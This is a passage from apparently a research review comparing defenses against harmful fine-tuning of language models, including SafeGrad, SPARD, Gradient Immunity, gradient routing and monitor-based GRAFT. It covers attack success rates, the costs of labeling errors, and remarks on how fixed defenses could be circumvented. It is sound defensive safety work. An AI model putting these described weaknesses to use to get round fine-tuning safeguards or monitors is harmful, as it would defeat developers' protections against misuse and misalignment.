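| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

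This comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the projection, because SafeGrad also uses a different safety loss from the method that mixes in examples.

The projection removes very little of each update. Even when all the customer's data were harmful, the cosine between the two gradients was only −0.16, so removing the conflicting component would shorten the customer's gradient by just over 1%. This helps explain why accuracy hardly suffers, and suggests why a fixed version would be easy to get around. SafeGrad can adapt if training leads to harmful answers in another way, because that also raises the safety loss and so changes a. It does depend on the safety prompts and the original model's answers to them remaining adequate throughout training. Harm that those prompts don't cover could still get through.

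*SPARD* (2026) also uses the current safety gradient, a, but only when the safety loss L exceeds a threshold τ. It moves the weights by −(L − τ) a / |a|². If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, this is the shortest step that brings it back to the threshold. For example, if L is 0.5, τ is 0.3 and |a|² is 4, the step is −0.05a, which lowers the loss by about 0.2.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a gate to the network and fixes the gate's test before the developer releases the model. The gate measures the ratio between an activation's size before and after multiplication by a matrix, and stops gradients from flowing back when the ratio is low. Harmful examples tend to have a lower ratio than safe ones, including harmful examples that weren't used to build the gate. This kept the attack success rate at its pre-release level. But the threshold had to be strict enough to cover all the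 developer's known harmful examples, and on harder data the gate let fewer safe examples through.

The methods differ in when they determine what to block or route:

| Method | Basis for the decision | When the method determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | Labels on the data | Before training |
| GRAFT | Monitor's verdict | For each new answer |
| Adapters initialized with a hacking direction | Activations on synthetic pairs | Once, before training |
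| Nadaf's reckless-writer projections | Activations of the original model | Once, before training |
| Nadaf's weight constraint | Weight changes of finished models | Once, before training |
| *Gradient Immunity* | Calibrated gate | Once, before release |
| SafeGrad | Safety gradient | At every step |
| *SPARD* | Safety gradient | When the safety loss is too high |

Nadaf's projection and *Gradient Immunity* both worked with fixed tests on activations, but they also blocked some learning that a developer might want to keep. The successful defenses that act directly on gradients get their direction from the current model.

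### What mistakes cost

A missed harmful example does less damage with a router than with a filter. A filter with an AUC of 0.865 that removes 20% of the data misses 24% of the bad examples, which may be enough to teach the whole behavior. If a router used the same labels in the model with weights r and s, about 19% of the behavior would remain after deleting s.

Wrongly flagging a good example can do more harm with a router than with a filter, which only drops the example. A router uses it to train the part that the developer will delete, and while that part is active, the rest of the network has less error to learn from. If the router flagged 20% of the examples of a useful skill, r would learn only 44% of the skill in the same model, whereas a filter would leave enough examples to teach it fully. Training the kept part alone on some clean data largely solves this problem, which is why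 both selective masking and GRAFT do it. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* states that nobody had tested how false alarms affect routing, but Shilov and colleagues did vary both kinds of labeling error.

A projection applies to all examples, so a badly chosen direction affects every update. If the direction is unrelated to the behavior, the projection neither helps nor hurts much, as with Nadaf's random subspaces. If the direction also serves useful skills, the model loses some of them, and more data along that direction can't restore them while the projection is in place.

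A reversed sign, like the one that gave a fine-tuned Qwen an AUC of 0.247, would make a filter or a direction-based router act on the wrong examples. The reversal would not affect Nadaf's projections, because they remove movement both ways along a direction. SafeGrad blocks movement only one way, but it takes the sign from the current safety loss.

Routing also lets the developer check for mistakes before deleting the routed part. The same training run provides a model with that part and a model without it, and comparing the two shows which useful skills the deletion would remove.
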